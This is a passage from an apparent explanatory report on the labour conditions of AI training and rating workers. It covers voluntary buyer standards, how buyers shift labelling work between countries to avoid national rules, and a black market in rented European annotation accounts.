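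These gains lasted only as long as the company did. A client that had adopted the same standards could have carried them over to its next vendor, and Fairwork now offers a certificate to buyers that write its standards into their contracts. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI developers, asks buyers in its guidelines to pay at least a local living wage, test a task before launching it, and give workers clear instructions and a way to ask questions. A buyer that follows these guidelines can improve conditions at every vendor it uses, but workers cannot enforce them.

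### Why the work can move

National rules have a limited effect when a buyer can order the same labels from another country. Suppose an hour of general rating costs a buyer $8 in Kenya and $8.50 in the Philippines. If a new law adds $1 to the Kenyan price, the buyer saves 50 cents an hour by moving, and the Kenyan workers lose the jobs the law was meant to improve. Governments know that buyers can move. Kenyan officials celebrated a $10 million pledge from the Philippine-based outsourcing firm ADEC Innovations, which came with 2,000 jobs. Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the Kenyan government has sided with Meta because it wants such jobs.

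Work also crosses borders without the buyer's knowledge. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training, advertised with screenshots from Outlier. Someone in a poorer country who rents such an account can reach better-paid tasks, but the vendor's records show a different person in Europe. If the vendor closes the account, the renter can hardly demand the written reasons that European law requires. The trade gives Scale good reason to check workers' identities, but not to send their data to advertisers.

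Work that needs people in a particular place is harder to move. A developer that wants people living in the Netherlands to judge Dutch conversations, or Californian lawyers to check answers, has to accept local law or do without them. People in dozens of countries can do general rating in English. For that work, a law that applies to the buyer wherever its workers live would be much harder to avoid than one that applies only to the vendor's office.
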